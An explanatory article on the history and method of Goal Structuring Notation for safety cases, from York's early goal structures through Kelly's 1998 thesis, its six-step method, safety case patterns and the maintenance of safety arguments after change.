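# Tim Kelly's Goal Structuring Notation and his 1998 thesis on arguing safety

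## Safety cases and York's first goal structures, up to 1995

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a graphical notation for presenting the argument that a system is acceptably safe. Boxes hold the claims, circles point to the evidence, and arrows show what supports what. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly, then a doctoral student there, gave it clear definitions and a method in his 1998 thesis. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), it is now the most commonly used notation for safety arguments.

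The notation exists to support safety cases. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a safety case as a clear, thorough and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular ...". He says "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the argument has to measure the system against some idea of tolerable risk. Almost anything, even a house brick in Kelly's example, is dangerous if misused, so the argument also has to specify the context. The term "safety case" also covers the document that presents the argument, which causes some confusion. Kelly points out that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" that contains no compelling argument.

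### From following rules to arguing safety

Older safety law prescribed what engineers had to do. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) gives the example of a rule that rivet holes must be drilled, not punched. Operators satisfied the regulator by following the rules. Such rules work well for familiar machines, but they come from past accidents and offer little guidance on new designs.

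The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to write safety cases, which it began doing for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended a similar approach for industry in general, in which those who create a risk should control it and regulations should set goals without prescribing the means. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted rules that would have required something close to a safety case from hazardous sites. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy then led the European Community to require a "safety report" from such sites, on the British model.

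The offshore oil and gas industry still worked under an older permit system when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed the Robens approach and recommended safety cases for the industry. Kelly notes that some safety standards existed before both Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster, but the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically. The new regime made them responsible for demonstrating this. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. This before-and-after figure is encouraging, but it cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in the industry.

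A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to an accident, such as a car's brakes not responding. A fault tree starts from one hazard and works down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A safety integrity level (SIL) sets how rigorously engineers must develop a component, given the harm its failure could do. Civil aviation grades its software similarly. The 1993 guideline DO-178B set 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for software at Level D.

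### The trouble with prose

Most safety cases of the early 1990s were long prose documents that summarised and linked other long documents. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid listed the problems they had found in safety cases from aerospace, cars, nuclear power and railways. The argument was hard to find. The York researchers always had to annotate and cross-reference an industrial safety case before they could follow it, though they often then found a convincing argument. Calculations appeared without their formulae. Assumptions were known only to a few key engineers, on whom the case depended in practice. Different analyses of the same system sometimes contradicted one another because nobody had managed the flow of results between them.

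Kelly later published an anonymised excerpt from a real safety case in which a reader cannot tell what the engineers are claiming. It carries forward "the assumptions of [7] Section 3.4", refers to hazard 17 in section 5.7 of another document, and concludes that operating limits will be needed while more data is gathered.

Changes to a system made these problems worse. In their 1995 paper *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid imagine a reactor whose software shuts it down at a certain temperature, and an operator who wants to raise that limit by one degree. If the new program is identical to the old one except for that number, the old test results still count. But if the number goes from 127 to 128, the compiler may choose a faster set of instructions because 128 is a power of two. The structure of the program has then changed, and the old results do not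 carry over directly. An engineer can work out which evidence is still valid only if the safety case records why the tests counted as evidence. Wilson and colleagues observed that without that record, people tended to redo more of the justification than they needed to.

The authors based this diagnosis on their own experience and gave no counts. They thought most existing safety cases were sound "if not obviously compelling", and much of their complaint was about cost.

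### Toulmin, KAOS and the Safety Argument Manager

York's answer came out of two projects, ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) and its successor ASAM-II, in the research group of John McDermid, the university's professor of software engineering. A British research council funded both. Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register, Logica and York Software Engineering were ASAM-II's industrial partners. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a submission to a national assessment of research, says that ASAM began by applying the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work directly to industrial safety cases.

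Toulmin had set out his model in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). It divides a single step of reasoning into parts, and a boiler will do to illustrate them:

- The claim is the conclusion: this boiler is safe to run at its working pressure.
- The grounds are the facts offered for it: the boiler held one and a half times that pressure in a test.
- The warrant is the rule that licenses the step from grounds to claim: a boiler that passes such a test will hold its working pressure.
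- The backing is the reason to trust the warrant, here the engineering knowledge and experience behind the test.
- The qualifier says how strongly the claim follows, with a word such as "presumably".
- The rebuttal names the exceptions: unless the shell has corroded since the test.

Toulmin's approach probably appealed to people who kept finding evidence with no stated warrant. Rushby, however, calls Toulmin's influence on the field unfortunate, because Toulmin was writing about contested subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not even agree on the premises. In classical logic, a reader who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin's approach gives up that separation of reasoning from subject matter, and Rushby thinks engineers should keep it.

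York's reason for moving on was more practical. Industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. The University of York says little more, but the difficulty is easy to reconstruct. Toulmin's layout breaks down a single step of an argument, and a safety case has a great many steps. A regulator may want the argument for the whole vehicle on one page, then the part about the braking software, then a single calculation. An engineer can chain Toulmin's steps together by making the grounds of one the claim of the next, but the chain has no natural summary.

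Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do, already had a structure with that property. In KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed, an analyst states what the system should achieve and refines each goal into sub-goals until each one can be assigned to a person, device or program. York combined this hierarchy with Toulmin's insistence on a stated reason for every step. Toulmin's warrant became, roughly, a "strategy" between a goal and its sub-goals. The influence of KAOS probably explains why York's early goals were requirements. Goals did not become claims that are either true or false until Kelly's thesis.

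McDermid described the approach in a 1994 journal paper, *Support for safety cases and safety arguments using SAM*. SAM, the Safety Argument Manager, was the projects' prototype software. It had editors for goal structures, system models and the usual safety analyses, all working from one database. York used this shared database to address the contradictions between analyses. It treated hazards, faults, failures and accidents all as "conditions" with causes and consequences, so a failure rate from one analysis could be used in the next without anyone copying it by hand.

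### The notation as York published it in 1995

Wilson and colleagues presented the fullest early account of the notation at a workshop in Bruges in September 1995. They split a safety case into a high-level argument and the supporting evidence. The argument might be that two parallel control lanes are enough to meet the safety requirements, as long as they fail independently. The evidence would then be failure-rate calculations for the hardware and an analysis showing that no common cause can disable both lanes. A goal structure lays out the argument, with the evidence attached. The table lists the notation's elements, illustrated with the paper's example of a computer-aided braking system for cars.

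| Element | Meaning in 1995 | Instance in the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "A requirement, target or constraint" on the system or a part of it | The system should be highly available |
| Model | A description of the system or its surroundings, to which a goal refers | The functional model of the Mark I design |
| Strategy | A rule that breaks goals down into sub-goals | Look for hazards, then build a fault tree for each |
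| Justification | The reason for using a strategy | A section of the quality plan |
| Assumption | Something a strategy relies on | None shown |
| Constraint | A restriction on how engineers may meet a goal | Follow the motor industry's software guidelines |
| Solution | Evidence, analysis or design material that meets a goal directly | The fault tree for one hazard |
| Choice | A record of alternative strategies | None shown |
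| Criterion | A measure or procedure for judging whether the system meets a goal | None shown |

A goal usually had an owner, a "stakeholder" such as the customer or the regulator. Unlike an ordinary goal, a constraint, such as the requirement that no single failure may lead to a hazard, applied to every strategy below it.

The paper also gave eight principles for building a case. An engineer starts by writing the customer's and regulator's safety requirements as top-level goals, and then adds the requirements of standards and the acceptable levels of risk, some of them as constraints. Strategies break these goals down and show how design decisions meet them. The engineer must write down the justification and assumptions for each strategy. Where the designers considered alternatives, the engineer records the choice and the criteria for it in the structure, and also links each goal to the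 part of the system it concerns. The last two principles are to plan the detailed analyses so that their contribution to the higher goals is clear, and then to carry them out.

### The braking example

The example came from a real case study at York, though the authors warn against reading it as a definitive design. The top goal is to "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System". This goal has a model of the concept attached to it, and a justification for having such a system, which is that speed limits had risen relative to human reaction time. The first strategy, to formulate general design principles, produces four goals: the system should have alternative braking mechanisms of differing sophistication, tolerate faults, be highly available, and contain no single point of failure that leads to a hazard.

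The second strategy adopts a design called Mark I. A process called IN reads and checks the sensors. Three algorithms then each compute a brake pressure. BASIC makes the pressure proportional to the pedal, ENHANCED1 adds anti-lock braking based on axle loads, and ENHANCED2 gives full anti-lock braking on each wheel. A MONITOR process selects the most sophisticated result available, falling back to BASIC if necessary, and OUT sends the command to the brakes.

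To find the hazards, the engineers ran a HAZOP, a study of what happens if each flow in a design deviates in each of several standard ways, named by guide words. Mark I has 11 data flows, and the study used six guide words: omission, commission (a value when there should be none), early, late, detectably wrong and undetectably wrong. That gave 66 deviations to consider, and SAM generated the list from the model so that nobody could overlook a flow. The study found seven hazards, most of them from deviations in the final signal to the brakes. Three were catastrophic: no braking, locked wheels, and brakes that go on or off unexpectedly. The other four were major, including "inappropriate control", where the braking is out of proportion to what the driver asked for.

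The paper carries that one through to a fault tree. Write W₁ and W₂ for a wrong value getting through from ENHANCED1 or ENHANCED2, and N₁ and N₂ for those algorithms delivering no value at all. BASIC can only do harm when both of the others are silent, and it delivers a wrong value through memory corruption (M), failure of the data bus (D), sensor failure (S) or an error in its algorithm (A). The hazard H is then:

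H = W₁ ∨ W₂ ∨ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ (M ∨ D ∨ S ∨ A))

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Multiplying out the last bracket gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the hazard:

H = W₁ ∨ W₂ ∨ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ M) ∨ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ D) ∨ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ S) ∨ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ A)

There are six cut sets, and two of them contain a single event, a wrong value from one of the enhanced algorithms. This violates the design goal that no single failure should lead to a hazard, so the engineers added a requirement that both enhanced algorithms "fail silent", that is, deliver nothing when they go wrong. In the formula, this turns W₁ into N₁, which is dangerous only in combination with two other failures. The other four cut sets all end in a fault that makes BASIC wrong. Because BASIC is the last resort, the engineers required it to have high integrity and chose triple modular redundancy,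 in which three copies run in parallel and the system uses the majority result.

The best thing in the paper is that the analysis changes the design and the goal structure records why. The record also lets a reader see a gap in the argument for redundancy that would have been much harder to see in a prose safety case. Three copies of one program protect against memory corruption in one of them, but they share any error in the algorithm, and the published structure does not answer that objection.

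### What was still missing

The goals in the braking structure include a requirement ("CABS should be fault tolerant"), a task ("Do HAZOPS") and a heading that stands in for a list ("BASIC Requirements"). None of these is a statement that a reviewer could call true or false. The paper remarks that the goal about single failures could have been drawn as a constraint, but was drawn as a goal because that was simpler. It also says that solving the sub-goals "entails" solving the goal above. This strong logical claim does not hold in the example, because a braking system could meet all four design principles and still apply the wrong pressure for the weight of the car.

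York's own papers also disagreed about what goals and solutions were. For Fenelon and colleagues, writing in the same year, a goal was anything that a stakeholder in design and assessment "wishes to be achieved", including the profitability of a power plant. They defined a solution as an action or product that satisfies a goal, whereas solutions in the Bruges paper were mainly evidence and analysis. As late as 2002, Gurr complained in *Argument Representation for Dependable Computer-Based Systems* that most notations of this kind gave little help in understanding what their elements mean, and therefore in judging whether an argument is good.

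Early users such as Rolls-Royce got promising results in industrial trials but ran into the same problem. The University of York concedes that their use of the notation "lacked consistency" and that the early papers contained no canonical definition. The eight principles covered what an engineer should record, but not how to word a goal or check that a set of sub-goals was enough, so two competent people could draw quite different structures from the same evidence.

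## The notation and the six-step method in Kelly's 1998 thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, Kelly set out to fix the meanings of the symbols and provide a procedure for using them, which York's early papers had not done. The University of York credits the thesis with reducing ambiguity about what the notation was for, and says the method became essential to training engineers in GSN. The thesis also covers the reuse and maintenance of arguments. Kelly completed it in September 1998 and York's computer science department issued it as report YCST 99/05, which is probably why some authors date it 1998 and others 1999. The university uses both dates in one document. The report number appears in *Library*, a reading list from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an association for people who work in system safety.

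The club also maintains the current definition of the notation, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which reprints the six-step method with Kelly's permission. The grammar and rules of meaning below follow the standard's wording, which developed over three versions, so some refinements date from after 1998.

### From requirements to claims

The goals York used in 1995 were mostly requirements. In his later papers, Kelly describes goals as "claims about the system". Weaver, Despotou and colleagues add in *Combining Software Evidence* that each goal is either true or false, even if it is qualitative or partly subjective.

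In the braking example, "CABS should be fault tolerant" would become something like "The braking system still works after any single component failure", a claim for which a reviewer can request evidence. The task "Do HAZOPS" would drop out, and the HAZOP report would become evidence for some claim, perhaps that the study covered every data flow in the design. Requirements stay in the argument as claims that the system meets them, as in SCSC's example "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met".

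The links between goals change too. They now represent an inference from smaller claims to a larger one, which a reviewer can challenge, rather than a plan for meeting a requirement by meeting smaller ones.

### The elements and the links

The table gives the six core elements, with the grammar and examples from SCSC.

| Element | Shape | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a sentence with a subject and a verb | System X can tolerate single component failures |
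| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of the reasoning, usually starting "Argument by" or "Argument over" | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A noun phrase that identifies an item of evidence | Fault Tree for Hazard H1 |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A noun phrase for a reference, or a full sentence for an explanation | All identified system hazards |
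| Assumption | Oval marked A | A full sentence | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A full sentence | Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach |

Every element also has an identifier, such as G1 for a goal or Sn1 for a solution. A hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has deliberately left that line of argument unfinished. This is useful early in a project, when the engineers know what they must show but have not yet done the tests.

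The list leaves out model, constraint, choice and criterion, which York used in 1995. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* still mentions models as a separate element, but a reference to a system model is now context.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. SupportedBy has a solid head and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. It can go from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It cannot go from a strategy straight to a solution, because evidence has to support a claim. InContextOf has a hollow head and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification.

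The grammar is strict because a goal has to mean the same thing to its author and its reader. SCSC gives the example "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", which can correctly be read in at least five ways. It could be about the software's functional requirements, for instance, or about the process of developing them. Each goal is limited to one claim for a similar reason. If an author writes in one goal that a design handles two kinds of fault, readers can easily mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about both.

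### What a goal structure asserts

Suppose goal G1 has two sub-goals, G2 and G3. Under SCSC's rules, anyone who draws this asserts that the truth of G2 and G3 together is sufficient to establish G1. With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the assertion is:

(G2 ∧ G3) → G1

Adding a strategy between G1 and its sub-goals doesn't change the formula. The strategy describes the inference for the reader, and an author should be able to delete every strategy from a goal structure without breaking the argument.

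Now give G1 two strategies, one leading to G2 and G3 and the other to G4 and G5. It would be natural to read these as two separate arguments, each good enough alone. But SCSC's rule is that G1 needs both:

(G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4 ∧ G5) → G1

If G5 is false, the author loses the stated support for G1, however good the other strategy is. The same applies to several solutions under one goal. An engineer with two independent arguments, either of which would be enough, has to say so in words, because two strategies side by side do not mean that either is enough alone.

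An assumption attached to a strategy adds a condition to the inference, so with an assumption A the first formula becomes (A ∧ G2 ∧ G3) → G1. Assumptions and context also apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, so the author need not repeat them, and nothing lower down may contradict them. A justification explains why the author chose a claim or strategy and does not alter its meaning. It applies only to that element, so an author who needs the same reason elsewhere has to link it again.

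Inheritance avoids a lot of repetition, but it can also hide a change of meaning. In SCSC's example, "software" at the top of an argument may cover everything that runs on the machine, while three levels down the author means only the application. Evidence about the application then seems to support a claim about all the software, even though nobody has argued anything about the operating system.

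The last rule forbids loops. A goal or solution can support several parents, but no goal may support itself, even indirectly. For example, an author cannot argue that an alarm is reliable because operators trust it, and also that operators are right to trust it because it is reliable.

The sources disagree somewhat about how strong these inferences are. "Sufficient to establish" sounds like proof, and York's 1995 paper used the word "entails". But Weaver and colleagues say that a provably valid and sound argument is unachievable for most systems, so GSN accepts inductive arguments, whose conclusions follow only with some probability. SCSC's advice to reviewers also treats these arguments as generally inductive. The sensible reading is that the author asserts that the sub-goals are enough for the purpose, and the reader decides whether to agree. Weaver and colleagues make the weaker standard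 too weak when they say that, if the premises are true, the conclusion "may be true". Even an irrelevant premise meets that standard, since a control system with a grey casing may well be safe. The premises of an inductive argument must make the conclusion more likely, and the core notation has no symbol for how much more.

### Building an argument in six steps

Kelly and McDermid's example is a computer-based control system with a primary and a secondary protection system. Their diagram has no strategy boxes, so the strategies here are reconstructions in SCSC's grammar. The numbering is also a reconstruction.

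Step 1 is to identify the goals, starting with the top goal. The writer of the argument asks what the reader most fundamentally needs to accept. A typical mistake is to jump ahead to a detail, such as "Interlocks fitted to machinery". The writer then skips the more important claim, that the risk from some hazard is now lower, and never explains why interlocks were the right choice. For the control system, the top goal is G1, "Control System is Safe".

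In step 2 the author defines the basis on which the goal is stated by asking what a reader must know to judge it, including the system, its surroundings and any unfamiliar terms. The word "safe" can stay undefined at this point because the rest of the argument gives it its meaning. Kelly and McDermid's example is weak here because it gives G1 no context. SCSC's example, a fictional factory press, is better. Its top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant, with references to the press design, its operation and the plant.

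In step 2, people often put evidence in a context box by mistake. If a goal includes a failure rate, the fault tree used to calculate that rate belongs in a solution. If it appears as context, readers will take it as background when they should be checking it.

Step 3 is to identify the strategy. The writer of the argument asks what reasons there are for thinking the goal true, and what would convince the reader. One common approach is to divide the claim, for instance by arguing that a system is safe because each of its sub-systems is. This needs care, since two safe sub-systems can be dangerous in combination. Another is to restate a general claim in terms closer to the evidence, so that "defence in depth" becomes a claim about three independent protection systems. For G1 the strategy is S1, "Argument over hazards and software development". It is a mistake to put a claim in the strategy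 itself, which SCSC calls a "load-bearing" strategy. If S1 read "Argument over hazards, all of which are rare", the claim that they are rare would not appear as a goal, so nothing would support it.

Step 4 does for the strategy what step 2 did for the goal. The author asks which of its terms need a definition, what it takes for granted, and why it is good enough. It is easy to miss a condition here, and SCSC does so in its own illustration of what a strategy is. It compares a strategy to the note between two lines of algebra:

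3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y  (divide both sides by y)

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note makes the step easy to follow and check, but the step is valid only if y is not zero. When y = 0, the first equation holds for every x, while the second holds only for x = 17/5. In GSN, "y is not zero" would be an assumption attached to the strategy.

In step 5, the author elaborates the strategy by writing out the claims that follow from it. Two claims follow from S1. G2 is that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated, and G3 is that the software was developed to an integrity level appropriate to the hazards. The author then returns to step 1 with each claim.

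In step 2, the context for G2 is the list of hazards from a functional hazard analysis (a study of what happens if each function of the system fails) and a set of tolerability targets, which define "sufficiently". Its strategy, S2, is to argue over each hazard in turn, which gives one claim each for H1, H2 and H3. The context for G3 is the same list of hazards and the guidelines that define the requirements for each integrity level. Its strategy, S3, is to argue over the two protection systems separately, which gives one claim that the primary system was developed to level 4 and another that the secondary system was developed to level 2.

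Authors also make what SCSC calls "leaps of faith" in step 5. Someone who knows the factory press well might support "Press is acceptably safe" directly with the claim that a cage surrounds the drive belts. A reader who doesn't know the press cannot see why that would be enough. Adding the intermediate claims fixes this. The argument then covers all the operating hazards, identifies the machinery trapping the operator's hands as one of them, and presents the cage as the measure that deals with it.

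Step 6 is to identify solutions. Once a claim needs no further breaking down, the author asks what evidence shows it to be true, and refers to that evidence as precisely as possible. The usual mistake is to do this too early, for example by supporting "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met" with a circle that says only "Plant design". The finished argument for the control system looks like this:

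- G1: Control System is Safe
  - S1: Argument over hazards and software development
    - G2: All identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated (context: hazards from the functional hazard analysis; tolerability targets)
      - S2: Argument over each identified hazard
        - G4: H1 has been eliminated. Solution: formal verification
        - G5: The probability of H2 is below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year (justification: this is the limit for catastrophic hazards). Solution: fault tree analysis
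        - G6: The probability of H3 is below 1 × 10⁻³ per year. Solution: fault tree analysis
    - G3: The software was developed to an integrity level appropriate to the hazards (context: hazards from the functional hazard analysis; integrity level guidelines)
      - S3: Argument over the primary and secondary protection systems
        - G7: The primary protection system was developed to level 4. Solution: process evidence for level 4
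        - G8: The secondary protection system was developed to level 2. Solution: process evidence for level 2

Formal verification here means a mathematical proof about the system's behaviour. Kelly and McDermid explain in a longer version of their paper that the process evidence consists of records such as audits of the tools and tests the developers used.

SCSC recommends that the lowest goal describe what the evidence itself shows, so this structure still skips a small step. It would need another goal between "H1 has been eliminated" and the proof, perhaps "The proof shows that no sequence of inputs leads to H1", which the reader could check against the proof.

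Suppose the evidence falls short, and the fault tree puts the probability of H2 at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The author could truthfully weaken G5 to "below 1 × 10⁻⁵", but SCSC's method then requires the author to recheck every claim that depends on it. H2 would be over the limit for a catastrophic hazard, so G2 would fail, and therefore G1 would too. The engineers would have to find better evidence or change the design.

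SCSC also adapts Kelly's steps to work upwards from evidence, for projects that have many analyses but no argument. The safety case's author asks what each analysis demonstrates, writes that as a goal, and looks for ways to combine these goals until they support a claim the safety case needs. SCSC recommends this only to people with experience of GSN. An author working this way may be tempted to read more into a report than it contains in order to fill a gap in the argument above it.

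### What the reader still has to judge

SCSC says that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. The control-system example follows the notation's rules reasonably well, but a regulator could still reject it.

The biggest question is whether the engineers found all the hazards. G2 covers only the identified hazards, whereas G1 is about safety without that limit. If the hazard analysis missed a fourth hazard, every claim below G1 could be true and G1 false. The author could make the gap visible by attaching the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". But by definition the author does not support an assumption, and too much of the argument depends on this one to leave it unsupported. It would be better as a goal, and in another of its examples SCSC places "All relevant hazards are identified" beside the claim that the hazard requirements are met. The evidence might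 be the method of the analysis, the competence of the people who did it, and a comparison with similar systems, although none of this can prove that the list is complete.

The structure does not explain why the primary system needs integrity level 4 and the secondary only level 2. SCSC discusses an example with the same allocation and says a reader could reasonably ask for a justification. Even if the levels are right, the evidence under G7 and G8 concerns how people developed the software, and careful people can still build software that does the wrong thing. Kelly notes that engineers typically regard process arguments as weaker than arguments about the product, though process arguments can add confidence to a direct argument. That fairly describes their role here, but the notation does not show it, because both legs connect to G1 with the same kind of arrow.

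G5 and G6 together allow a probability of up to about 1.001 × 10⁻³ per year that H2 or H3 occurs, and nearly all of that comes from H3. The diagram includes a justification for H2's limit but not for H3's. It also doesn't give H3's severity, so the reader has to look up the tolerability targets to find out whether once in a thousand years is acceptable. Both figures depend on fault trees, which are reliable only if their failure rates are accurate and failures in different components are independent, as the trees assume.

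## Reusing, maintaining and presenting safety arguments, 1997 to 2004

Engineers usually borrow from the last project when they write a safety argument, and they have to revise it once the system is in service. Between 1997 and 2004, Kelly and his York colleagues published methods for both reuse and revision, and began presenting GSN to audiences outside the British safety industry.

### Safety case patterns

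Engineers usually reused safety arguments by cutting and pasting text from an old safety case. In *Safety Case Patterns* (1998), Kelly and McDermid list the problems with this. The new system's context may differ from the old one's, so an assumption the argument depends on may not hold. Nobody keeps track of the copies, so a faulty argument can spread from one safety case to the next. Engineers also had no agreed way to write down the arguments that had worked well.

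Kelly and McDermid's remedy was the safety case pattern, an outline of a safety argument with blanks for the details of each system, plus written guidance on when to use it. They adapted the idea from software "design patterns", which were themselves inspired by the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander had described recurring features that make buildings pleasant to use. For example, people use a courtyard that has a path through it, a view out and something to look at, but avoid one with a single entrance and three solid walls.

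GSN needed extra symbols for this, which SCSC now defines in its standard.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Text in curly brackets, such as {System X} | A blank for the author to fill in |
| Small triangle under an element | The author still has to fill in the element's blanks |
| Hollow diamond under an element | The author still has to support the element |
| Solid ball on an arrow, with a number n | Repetition: the author repeats the link n times |
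| Hollow ball on an arrow | Option: the author includes the link once or leaves it out |
| Solid diamond where arrows branch | Choice: the author picks from the branches, for example one of two |

A small pattern for arguing function by function uses most of these. Under the top goal, "{System X} is Safe", the author repeats the goal "{Function Y} is safe" for each of the system's n safety-related functions. The author then chooses between two further claims: that the functions are independent, or that their interactions are not hazardous. Writing F₁ to Fₙ for the claims about the functions, I for independence and N for non-hazardous interactions, the pattern is:

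(F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ ∧ (I ∨ N)) → {System X} is safe

The "or" exists only in the pattern. Once the author picks a branch and deletes the other, every remaining claim must be true.

### The ALARP pattern in full

Kelly wrote one of the first complete patterns in February 1997. It covers the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that engineers keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the benefit. In condensed form, the structure is:

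- G1: The treatment of system hazards follows the ALARP principle (context: the identified hazards, with the level of risk of each)
  - G2: The system contains no intolerable risks (context: definition of "intolerable"). Choose one:
    - If no hazard was ever intolerable, cite the hazard log as the solution
    - Otherwise, G5: The engineers have dealt with the risk from {Hazard X}. Repeat for each hazard that was once intolerable, and choose one:
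      - G6: {Hazard X} can no longer occur
      - G7: The risk from {Hazard X} is now tolerable, and G8 also holds for it
  - G3: All tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable (context: definition of "tolerable")
    - G8: The risk from {Hazard X} is as low as reasonably practicable. Repeat for each tolerable hazard:
      - G10: {Hazard X} is unavoidable, because of some benefit the system provides
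      - G11: The engineers have taken measures to reduce the risk
      - G12: Reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive (context: definition of "disproportionate")
  - G4: The risk from all remaining hazards is negligible (context: definition of "negligible")
    - G9: The risk from {Hazard X} is negligible. Repeat for each such hazard

Suppose a system has one intolerable hazard, two tolerable ones and one negligible one. The engineers reduce the intolerable hazard to a tolerable level. Under the pattern, it then joins the other two tolerable hazards under G8, and the author has to show for all three that the hazard is unavoidable, that the engineers have acted on it, and that doing more would cost too much. An author working from memory might stop at the reduction and omit this argument for the first hazard.

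Kelly and McDermid insist that a pattern needs more than a diagram, and they document each pattern under 13 headings taken from a well-known book on software design patterns.

| Heading | Content for the ALARP pattern |
|---|---|
| Name and classification | ALARP safety argument pattern |
| Intent | To argue that the treatment of identified risks satisfies ALARP |
| Also known as | Risk reduction argument pattern |
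| Motivation | To show compliance for the whole system, and to treat hazards according to their risk |
| Applicability | Only where people accept ALARP as the way to weigh risk against cost |
| Structure | The diagram |
| Participants | The role of each element |
| Collaborations | The three definitions of risk must together cover every identified hazard |
| Consequences | The goals that the author still has to support |
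| Implementation | Fill in the context first, then sort the hazards; common pitfalls |
| Example applications | Still to be written |
| Known uses | A safety argument for an industrial press |
| Related patterns | A pattern for arguing safety by hazard mitigation |

One known use is weak evidence that patterns transfer well between projects. In the documentation, Kelly also writes that the hazard log is enough to support G2 if there were never any "tolerable" risks, when he clearly meant intolerable ones. A mistake in a shared pattern can spread to every project that uses it, as with cut-and-paste, but its maintainers can at least correct the pattern in one place.

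### Using a pattern outside its conditions

The function-by-function pattern shows how reuse can fail. On older aircraft each system has its own computer, which makes it easier to argue that the functions are independent. As Kelly explains in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* (2003), newer designs called integrated modular avionics run several functions on one computer, and a failure in one function can reach another through shared memory or a shared data bus. A team that copies the independence branch from an older aircraft into the argument for one of these designs will produce a well-formed goal structure that contains a false claim.

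The ALARP pattern has a similar limit. If a regulator sets a fixed maximum risk regardless of cost, an author cannot justify exceeding it by arguing that further reduction would be too expensive. A warning about this appears under the applicability heading, but an author can copy the diagram without reading it. Like the control-system argument, the pattern needs separate support for the claim that the hazard list is complete.

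### Keeping a safety case valid after a change

Engineers write most of a safety case before the system has run, using predictions of how the equipment and its operators will behave. British railway regulations of 1994 required owners to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate", but Kelly and McDermid found that such rules came with little advice on how to do it. They published a process for handling changes in 1999 and expanded it in 2001. Engineers first find out what a change has undermined (the damage phase) and then repair it (the recovery phase).

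They mention six steps but number only five. In their worked example, they return to step 2 to check the repair for side effects, which makes six steps if that check is counted separately. These steps are different from the six steps for building an argument.

| Phase | Change step |
|---|---|
| Damage | 1. Recognise a challenge to the safety case |
| Damage | 2. Express it as a challenge to particular GSN elements |
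| Damage | 3. Trace its impact through the links |
| Recovery | 4. Decide how to repair the argument |
| Recovery | Repeat step 2 for the repair, to find side effects |
| Recovery | 5. Recover the damaged argument |

A failure in the control system from Kelly and McDermid's earlier example can illustrate the process. G5 in that argument puts the probability of hazard H2 below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, on the strength of a fault tree. Suppose that H2 occurs when the primary protection system fails and the secondary system then does not respond. The fault tree predicts 4 × 10⁻⁴ primary failures per year and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the secondary system does not respond, so the probability of H2 is:

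4 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year

The first change step is to recognise the challenge. A hundred of these control systems have run for ten years each. The fault tree predicts 0.4 primary failures in that time, but the maintenance records show three. If the prediction were right, the probability of three or more failures would be below 1%, so the engineers should take the discrepancy seriously. At the observed rate of 3 × 10⁻³ failures per system per year, the probability of H2 is 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the limit.

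Someone has to collect these records and compare them with the safety case. Other challenges produce no such figures. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in train cabs. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption that they respond to warnings becomes false even though the equipment hasn't changed.

**Step 2 of handling a change is to express the challenge in GSN.** A challenge always starts at a requirement, an item of evidence or some context. Here it starts at the solution "Fault Tree Analysis", which the engineers mark with a cross.

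The third step in handling a change is to trace its impact. A challenge to a solution also challenges every goal that relies on it. In the published diagram, one circle stands for the fault trees of both H2 and H3, so a challenge to it affects both G5 and G6. From there the links lead up to G2, the claim that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and then to G1, "Control System is Safe". A challenge to context would also spread downwards, because everything below an element inherits its context.

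The engineers can follow this path on the diagram, but it shows only potential damage. They have to check the fault trees to find out what is actually wrong. If H3 does not depend on the primary protection system, they can conclude that G6 is unaffected. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for such a decision. G5 is false at the observed rate, so G2 and G1 are no longer supported.

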